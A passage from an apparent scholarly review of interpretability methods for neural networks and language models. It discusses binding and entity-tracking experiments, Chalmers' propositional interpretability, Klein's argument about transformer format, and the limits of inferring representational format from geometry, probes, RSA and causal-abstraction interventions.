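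The third experiment removed the ten strongest word directions from the activation. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the noun reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, but the model still answered 92% of questions correctly when asked which person matched a professional cue. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect. In Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 76.8%, with no sign of damage specific to binding.

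The result for Gemma-3-12B is harder to interpret. Accuracy at the noun fell from 88.3% to 73.6%, and the damage specific to binding was nearly as large as in the bigger model. But intervening on random directions also did some damage, and the two tasks weren't equally difficult to begin with. Dawlah and colleagues had decided in advance not to rely on such cases.

Word directions are therefore necessary for binding in one clear case, even though a probe finds little about roles in them. Both findings can be true because answering "the doctor" requires identifying both the role and the noun it belongs to, and the word directions may help to connect them.

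### Boxes whose contents change

A model that uses propositions should also be able to update them. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that describe the contents of seven boxes and then give instructions that change them, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

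Probes trained on the activation at the last "the" in CodeLlama-13B identified whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. The activations at the phrases describing the changes didn't contain an updated state of the affected boxes either. If the model worked through the changes one at a time at the last token, earlier states of the box should have been readable in earlier layers, but they weren't. The model seems to gather the relevant objects from the whole text at once, only after the question appears.

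This differs from Li, Nye and Andreas's account, in which the activations encode a continually updated model of the situation. Their models had bidirectional encoders and were further trained on the small worlds, and either of these differences may explain the discrepancy.

CodeLlama handles an instruction that adds an object with much the same mechanism it uses for the initial description. Attention heads connect the box number in the question with its earlier mentions and pass on the object's place in the order of the text. For removals, Tang and colleagues found a "remove tag" that makes the model less likely to name the object. A probe could read the tag at the object's token and, more accurately, at the box number. Erasing the tag at the object's token made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect.

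The model's tag therefore applies to an object wherever it is. This gives the right answer in the original texts, which never contain two objects of the same kind, but Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in other texts. When the hat was in Box 3 and the text said "Remove the hat from Box 0", CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and one pill was removed, CodeLlama also omitted the other in 56% of cases, and Llama did so in 27%. When an object was moved to another box, CodeLlama omitted it in 62% of cases, but Llama did so in only 1%. Erasing the tag corrected about 60% to 75% of the failures in the first two situations.

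Fodor and Pylyshyn's second claim requires an operation to respond to the structure of what it operates on. "Remove the hat from Box 0" should affect only the proposition that the hat is in Box 0. Here the operation depends on the hat but only weakly on the box, even though the activations contain information about both. The larger model made fewer such errors in every case, so it may have a better mechanism in addition to the tag.

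### Reading propositions without assuming their format

Chalmers proposes *propositional interpretability* as a goal for AI research. Much existing work identifies concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But we can know that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active without knowing whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the system treats a proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, an automatic record of a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

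Chalmers draws on two kinds of principles from philosophical theories of content to decide what a state represents. Under *information* principles, this depends on what the state correlates with, usually its causes, and under *use* principles, it depends on what the state does in later processing and behaviour. Probes rely on information, and Chalmers worries that correlations are easy to find. For example, a probe reads the tag at the box number in CodeLlama well, but the model doesn't seem to use it. Interventions can supply evidence of use. Probes also need examples for which someone knows whether the proposition is true, which is easy for Othello or boxes but hard for most real conversations.

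Relying on use alone also has problems. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave suitable travel advice, but Chalmers notes that it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". If the edit had changed a proposition made of reusable parts, we would expect it to work in both directions.

His programme doesn't assume a propositional format. He extends it to "generalised propositional attitudes", which can include a mouse's map-like representation of where places are, and says that a system can have such attitudes without a language of thought. A probe that outputs *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)* therefore tells us about the content of a representation but not its format, because the researchers chose the notation. Similarly, the words in which a model answers an imagery task don't show how it represented the figure.

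### Whether order is all a transformer can represent

Klein argues from the architecture of transformers that they lack the kind of propositional format humans have. He sorts formats by how much structure their operations preserve. A set has no order, a list has one order, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. He thinks human language needs at least a tree. He then asks which of these formats the residual stream can support.

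His starting point is that most operations in a transformer ignore the order of the tokens. If *X* is the table of input vectors, with one row per token, and *P* rearranges the rows, a transformer *T* without masking satisfies

*T*(*PX*) = *P* *T*(*X*).

Without position vectors, rearranging a transformer's input would only rearrange its output. Transformers need these vectors, which are like those used for image patches, to tell "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats". Klein compares the residual stream to a bag of Scrabble tiles, each with a long list of numbers on it.

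Most language models also use masking, which prevents a token from receiving information from later ones. As a result, the vectors for the first *n* tokens are the same whatever comes next. This gives the tokens an order, but Klein concludes that it rules out any richer structure, so the format is at best linear. In "To fish, you need a rod", the word "fish" is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant", it is a noun. Readers can revise their analysis of the word after reaching the end of the sentence, but a masked transformer can't go back and change the vector for "fish".

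He admits that the argument isn't decisive, because later positions could hold the structure of everything up to that point. But he sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this and thinks it would require each vector to hold too much.

An unordered collection can represent a tree if its members specify how they are linked. For "nurses treat doctors", a model can store "word 1 depends on word 2" and "word 3 depends on word 2" in any order. Every link joins an earlier word and a later one, so a masked transformer can store it at the later word. For example, the vector at "need" can record that an earlier "fish" is a verb that depends on it, without changing the vector at "fish". No position has to hold the whole tree, because attention can collect the links when the model uses them. Tensor products also show that a single vector can hold several constituents with their roles.

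The invariances limit how structure can arise from the arrangement of the tokens, but they don't limit what the vectors can contain. For example, the address that Dai and colleagues found at "Berlin" in a masked transformer includes an entity index that refers back to Jose, and changing that index changes the answer. This links one attribute to one person, whereas "the nurse who treated the doctor left" requires the model to use one group of linked words as part of another.

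## General limits on inferring format from geometry

Klein's argument relied on reordering the tokens, which makes no difference to most of a transformer's operations. Other changes alter the distances between a network's activations but make no difference to its outputs. These changes limit what can be inferred from geometry, because inferring format from distances assumes that the distances aren't an accident of how the network reaches its outputs.

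### The same outputs with different distances

The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights whose units only add up their weighted inputs. It turns an input **x** into hidden activations **h** = *W*<sub>1</sub>**x**, and then into the output *W*<sub>2</sub>**h**. Let *Q* be any invertible matrix of the right size. If we replace *W*<sub>1</sub> with *QW*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> with *W*<sub>2</sub>*Q*<sup>−1</sup>, the output is

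(*W*<sub>2</sub>*Q*<sup>−1</sup>)(*QW*<sub>1</sub>)**x** = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>**x**,

which is the same as before for every possible input. But the hidden activations are now *Q***h**, and the squared distance between two of them is

‖*Q*(**h**<sub>*i*</sub> − **h**<sub>*j*</sub>)‖² = (**h**<sub>*i*</sub> − **h**<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* (**h**<sub>*i*</sub> − **h**<sub>*j*</sub>).

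This always equals the old squared distance only if *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* is the identity matrix, which means that *Q* is a rotation or reflection.

Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs their activations. Inputs A, B and C give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so C is 1 away from both A and B. If *Q* multiplies the first unit's activation by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, the outputs stay the same, but C is now 10 away from B and still 1 away from A. A researcher would conclude from these distances that the network groups C with A. We made the same kind of change when we stretched the binary code.

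In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the weights that minimise the training error of such a network. In one example, each input item is a random vector, and the network learns where the item belongs in a hierarchy. They could choose weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix was highly structured, but its structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

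The geometry becomes fixed if we also require the weights to be as small as possible. Take a network with one hidden unit that has to multiply its input by 4. Weights of 4 and 1 would work, but their squares add up to 17. The smallest possible sum is 8, which requires weights of 2 and 2 or −2 and −2. Similarly, minimising the sum of all the squared weights in a larger network fixes every distance between hidden activations. Minimising the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights also fixes these distances, but it can lead to a different geometry. In the hierarchy task, minimising activations and output weights gives a similarity matrix that reflects the hierarchy, whereas minimising all the weights gives one that also reflects similarities among the inputs.

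Good performance on new inputs doesn't fix the geometry, because inserting *Q* leaves the output unchanged for those inputs too. The same is true of robustness to noise in the inputs. Noise in the weights is different. If we add small random errors *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> to the two layers, the output changes by roughly

*E*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>**x** + *W*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>**x**.

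The first term grows with the hidden activations and the second with the output weights. Braun and colleagues prove that the networks least affected by such noise minimise the two terms together, which fixes their geometry.

Trained networks are not a random sample of all the networks that compute the same function, because many training methods penalise large weights, and training from small initial weights tends to keep them small. This makes an elephant-shaped geometry unlikely, but inferring format from geometry then depends on an assumption about training. When Braun and colleagues moved at random through unrestricted solutions that all compute the same function, the correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably.

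### Non-linear units and normalisation

Many networks use units that set negative activations to zero, which rules out most choices of *Q*. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, −1) to (1, 1), which these units leave unchanged. If the negative value is set to zero first, the result is (1, 0), which the same turn takes to (0, 1). But we can still multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. Unlike a rotation, this rescaling changes the distances between activations.

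We can also add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. If its activation for input *i* is *n<sub>i</sub>*, it adds (*n<sub>i</sub>* − *n<sub>j</sub>*)² to the squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* without affecting the output.

Braun and colleagues tested this freedom in a network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. In a separate test, they stretched, duplicated or added units in ways that left the network's function exactly the same. Adding noise to the weights caused errors sooner in the altered networks than in the original, as the linear theory would suggest.

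Normalisation removes more of the freedom. Before each layer of a typical transformer reads from the residual stream, the network rescales the vector **x** to a standard length. Suppose we multiply everything written into the stream by *Q* and everything read from it by *Q*<sup>−1</sup>. The rescaling now divides by the length of *Q***x** instead of the length of **x**, so the outputs stay the same for every **x** only if

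‖*Q***x**‖ = *c*‖**x**‖

for some constant *c*. *Q* must then be a rotation or reflection, perhaps combined with a uniform change of scale, and the relative distances don't change. The inserted matrix is therefore much less of a threat to studies of the residual stream than to studies of hidden layers in simpler networks.

This freedom remains inside attention heads. In the basic design, the dot product of a query **q** and a key **k** equals that of *A*<sup>T</sup>**q** and *A*<sup>−1</sup>**k** for any invertible matrix *A*. Distances among the keys can therefore change without affecting attention, provided the queries change to match. Two separately trained transformers could also compute the same function in quite different ways, and normalisation does not prevent this.

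Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is an extreme example of computation in an unreadable format. *Representation biases* points out that such a system could combine constituents systematically even though nobody could find them in its internal states without the right decoder. However, the method is too slow for many practical uses, and similar computational overhead may lead trained networks to use simpler formats.

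### Unequal shares of the variance

Even if the geometry is stable, its most prominent pattern may not be the most important one for the computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones: an easy one, whether a certain digit was 1, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on new lists, using the same final hidden layer.

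In that layer, the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard one for about 5%. For a question whose answer is "yes" half the time, this share is proportional to the squared distance between the average activations for "yes" and "no". A tenfold difference in variance means the averages are about 3.2 times as far apart for the easy question. The output weights can make up for the smaller separation, so both answers can be equally reliable.

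Lampinen and colleagues studied a network that answered an easy question and a hard one. The first two principal components of its activations showed two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question. With only these components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to answer both. RSA was also misleading, because two networks that computed only hard answers could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

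The imbalance arises partly because networks learn the easy answer first, and teaching them the hard one first narrowed the gap. There are also more ways to compute a hard answer, so its variance may be spread over several intermediate results. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, answers earlier in the output took up more variance than later ones.

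The direction of the bias isn't always predictable. Image classifiers represented colour most strongly without residual connections and shape most strongly with them, although both kinds learned colour first.

The prominent features are still real features of the computation, but they are not necessarily the only ones. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the easy answer, without affecting the hard one, by moving the activations along the easy answer's direction. The hard answer had its own direction, and a smaller push along that direction reversed it. Variance also affected later learning, since new classifiers trained on this layer relied mostly on the easy answer when both answers were highly informative.

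Interventions may not correct that mistake, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. *Representation biases* recommends describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which parts the known features explain. In the example with two questions, a researcher who erased the easy feature would find that the system still answered the hard question correctly, and would know to look for something else.

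### Matches that come from the stimuli

Two dissimilarity matrices can also match because of the inputs. Dujmović and colleagues trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present but performed near chance without it.

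In one version, the distances between the pixel positions matched the distances between categories in the ordinary classifier. The RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as between two ordinary classifiers. When the positions had no such relationship, the score was much lower. Dujmović and colleagues obtained a similar result with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex. A network relying on a small patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

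Such a coincidence can occur even when the target's own geometry is not used to place the pixels, so it may be less unlikely outside the laboratory than the earlier results suggest. In the last experiment, the pixels were placed using only the hierarchy of the categories. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched human brain data as well as one trained on natural images. A researcher might infer from this match that both the brain and the network represent a hierarchy of categories, when the network may represent only the position of a pixel.

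The choice of stimuli can also hide or reveal a difference between two systems. Suppose one system compares points by the distance between them and another by their direction from the origin. The points (1, 5) and (5, 1) are far apart by both measures, so both systems distinguish them. The points (1, 1) and (5, 5) are just as far apart in distance but lie in the same direction, so only the first system distinguishes them.

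Random networks can look alike because of similarities among their inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts a similarity score for this effect. The adjusted score was 0.43 for two random image networks and 0.72 for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. The adjusted score distinguishes the two pairs, but 0.43 is still high for networks that have learned nothing.

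*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetry among the stimuli as another confound. For example, the stimuli might be lines at eight evenly spaced orientations, from 0 to 157.5 degrees. If a system treats all orientations alike, the distance between its activations for two different lines depends only on the angle between the lines, which has four possible values. If these distances increase with the angle in two such systems, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances will be 1, even if one system's activations form a flat circle and the other's form a curve winding through many dimensions.

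Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful for comparing data with matrices derived from explicit hypotheses, and they don't claim to have shown that confounds caused any published result. Their later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, recommends altering images to remove suspected confounds.

### RSA as evidence of resemblance

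Some philosophers think a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same geometry represent things in the same way by definition. But whether they have the same geometry can depend on which images a researcher shows them, so this definition would need to specify the right set of images.

Williams and Colling (2017) argue in *From symbols to icons* that cognitive neuroscience has moved from treating representations as arbitrary symbols to treating them as icons, which represent by resemblance. RSA is one of their main examples, but their view doesn't make geometry sufficient to establish format. The resemblance they mean is between patterns of relations, as in a structural representation, though it comes in degrees and can be weaker than a homomorphism.

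Almost anything resembles something else in this sense, so Williams and Colling add the condition "no representation without exploitation". A map of London may have the same structure as countless other things, but it represents London for a traveller who uses that structure to get to King's Cross. RSA can therefore provide evidence of the resemblance, but other evidence is needed to show that the system exploits it.

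They also argue that resemblance can explain why content matters to behaviour. A rat finds its way partly because the structure of its internal map matches its surroundings, so the property that makes the map a representation also helps to explain the rat's success. However, they apply the same idea to thermostats, in which a metal strip's curvature varies with temperature. Because a thermostat never compares one curvature with another, its code is organised but isn't a structural representation on Shea's stricter classification.

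The philosopher Adina Roskies is more cautious about RSA in brain scanning. She treats the measured patterns as proxies for the brain's real vehicles, and the representations researchers infer from them as provisional. Her caution suits brain scans because each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can record the vehicles themselves, but they still need to show which relations the network exploits.

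### The decoder's dictum

Probing raises the same question of whether the system uses the information. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) reconstructs and rejects the argument for the "decoder's dictum", the principle that if we can decode information from neural activity, we have strong evidence that the activity represents it.

The argument starts from the premise that successful decoding reveals information in the activity. Ritchie and colleagues accept this, and also that if the brain uses a code, there must be some way to decode it. But a given method may still fail. For example, single neurons in some of a macaque's face areas strongly represent whose face it is seeing, but researchers could not decode this from brain scans of the same areas.

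Another premise is that a state represents the information it carries, provided the information is in a form the system can use. This is controversial in philosophy, but Ritchie and colleagues grant it for the sake of argument.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the premise that a linear classifier is a good stand-in for the brain's own decoding. Its supporters argue that a neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so any information a linear classifier can extract should also be available to the brain. But training fits the classifier's weights to the researcher's labels, and nothing makes them resemble the weights the brain uses. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they exploit any difference in activity that helps predict the labels.

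In one brain-scanning study, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, even though most cells in V5/MT+ respond to motion direction and fewer than half in V1 do. The classifiers seem to have used a bias in the responses of early visual areas that has little to do with how those areas encode motion.

Complete recordings remove this measurement problem in artificial networks, but a probe can still decode information that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe could read the "remove" tag at a token where CodeLlama didn't use it.

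Showing that decoding predicts behaviour helps, though Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough. If one area carries information that another has to reformat before the brain can use it, the first area's activity will still correlate with behaviour. They propose using a psychological model to test whether the structure of the activation space predicts behaviour. Under signal detection theory, for instance, people should answer faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two answers. Ritchie and Thomas Carlson found in experiments that people categorised images faster when the brain activity was further from a classifier's boundary. This result is more relevant to format than decoding accuracy alone, because the prediction depends on distances in the activation space.

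### How interventions can fit any algorithm

An intervention tests what a network uses, but the researcher has to decide which part of an activation corresponds to which part of the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this decision can determine the result.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. An invertible function, called the alignment map, converts the network's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher replaces one variable's coordinates with those from another input, converts the result back into activations and lets the network continue. The test counts as a success if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

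Our one-hot code, which has no digits, can pass such a test for binary digits. Let the alignment map be a table that translates the eight activations into the binary codes for 0 to 7. To change 3 into 7, we look up 3 and get (0, 1, 1), replace its first digit with the first digit of 6, which is 1, and use the table to translate (1, 1, 1) back into the one-hot activation for 7. The network then behaves as though the number were 7, but the digits we recombined came entirely from the table.

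A linear version of the test would detect this. One direction separates the activations for 4 to 7 from those for 0 to 3. If we move the activation for 3 along this direction until it is as far along as the activation for 6, the unit for 3 falls only to 0.75 and the units for 4 to 7 each rise to 0.25, so the unit for 3 is still the most active.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and have, for every possible output, an activation that produces it. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. The map can then identify which inputs the swapped parts of the activations came from and supply an activation that produces the required answer.

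This is similar to Anderson's mimicry argument, with the alignment map in place of his translation between pictures and propositions.

In experiments, the alignment map was a reversible neural network. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The alignment was perfect even in language models with random weights. It also succeeded in small trained models that could not do the task.

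In a simpler task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, success fell in the third layer, which might suggest that this layer no longer contained the variables. With non-linear maps, success was nearly perfect in all three layers.

But the non-linear maps didn't always succeed. An algorithm that copies one of the vectors and does the rest in a single step stayed at about 50% with every map. More importantly, the map for the sentence task failed on test sentences with names missing from its training data. This suggests that it had partly memorised the names instead of finding a general variable in the model.

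Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions when researchers have reason to expect a linear code. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In their experiments, linear maps followed the model's learning more closely than complex ones did. They find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

### Distances that the next layer can read

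One way to deal with the inserted matrix is to measure distances by their effect on the next layer. If *W* holds the weights of that layer, let

*d<sub>W</sub>*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*W*(**h**<sub>*i*</sub> − **h**<sub>*j*</sub>)‖.

Inserting *Q* changes the activations to *Q***h** and the next layer's weights to *WQ*<sup>−1</sup>, so *d<sub>W</sub>* stays the same. In our example, C is again at a distance of 1 from both A and B. A unit with outgoing weights of zero also no longer contributes to the distance.

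A transformer layer doesn't have just one such distance, because each attention head and the feed-forward part read the residual stream through their own matrices. Researchers would have to say which component they think uses the geometry and calculate the distances for that component. The results would be useful even if no component used a prominent pattern, because they would show that the pattern isn't part of the vehicle as Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define it.

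We could also measure effects much later in the network. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares systems by the quantities on which their choices depend. In a simulation, fluctuations that two systems shared but that were irrelevant to the task came to dominate the RSA score and had little effect on the new measure. However, systems with different formats can make the same choices, so the closer a measure is to the output, the less it reveals about the format of earlier representations.

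### New cases and predicted errors

Testing a comparison on new cases helps with both confounded stimuli and flexible maps. Dujmović and colleagues' networks no longer matched when the images lacked the added pixel, and Sutter and colleagues' map failed on new names. In each case, the researchers' comparison failed to generalise. Whether the network itself generalises is a separate question, and Braun and colleagues showed that a network's ability to generalise does not determine its geometry.

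A linear probe trained on a few numbers can generalize to others whether the network uses a magnitude code or a binary one, so success on new cases doesn't always identify the format. The network's errors can help distinguish between formats. Suppose a network represents the number 3, and small random changes to the activations cause later layers to treat it as a different number. The most likely errors are 2 and 4 with a magnitude code, and 1, 2 and 7 with a binary code. With a one-hot code, all the other numbers are equally likely.

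If later layers read each digit separately, the stretched code, like the plain binary one, would rarely produce a 4, even though its distances correlate fairly well with magnitude. If later layers only add up its three activations, 2 and 4 would be the most common mistakes. The activations are the same in both cases, but the network uses them as a magnitude when the task requires only the sum and as a binary number when it requires the separate digits.

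This kind of test also weakens Anderson's argument, which left theorists free to choose the processes that act on a representation. In a trained network, the weights already determine what happens to any activation, including one we have disturbed. Someone who proposes a different format must keep those weights fixed when predicting the errors that the disturbance causes.
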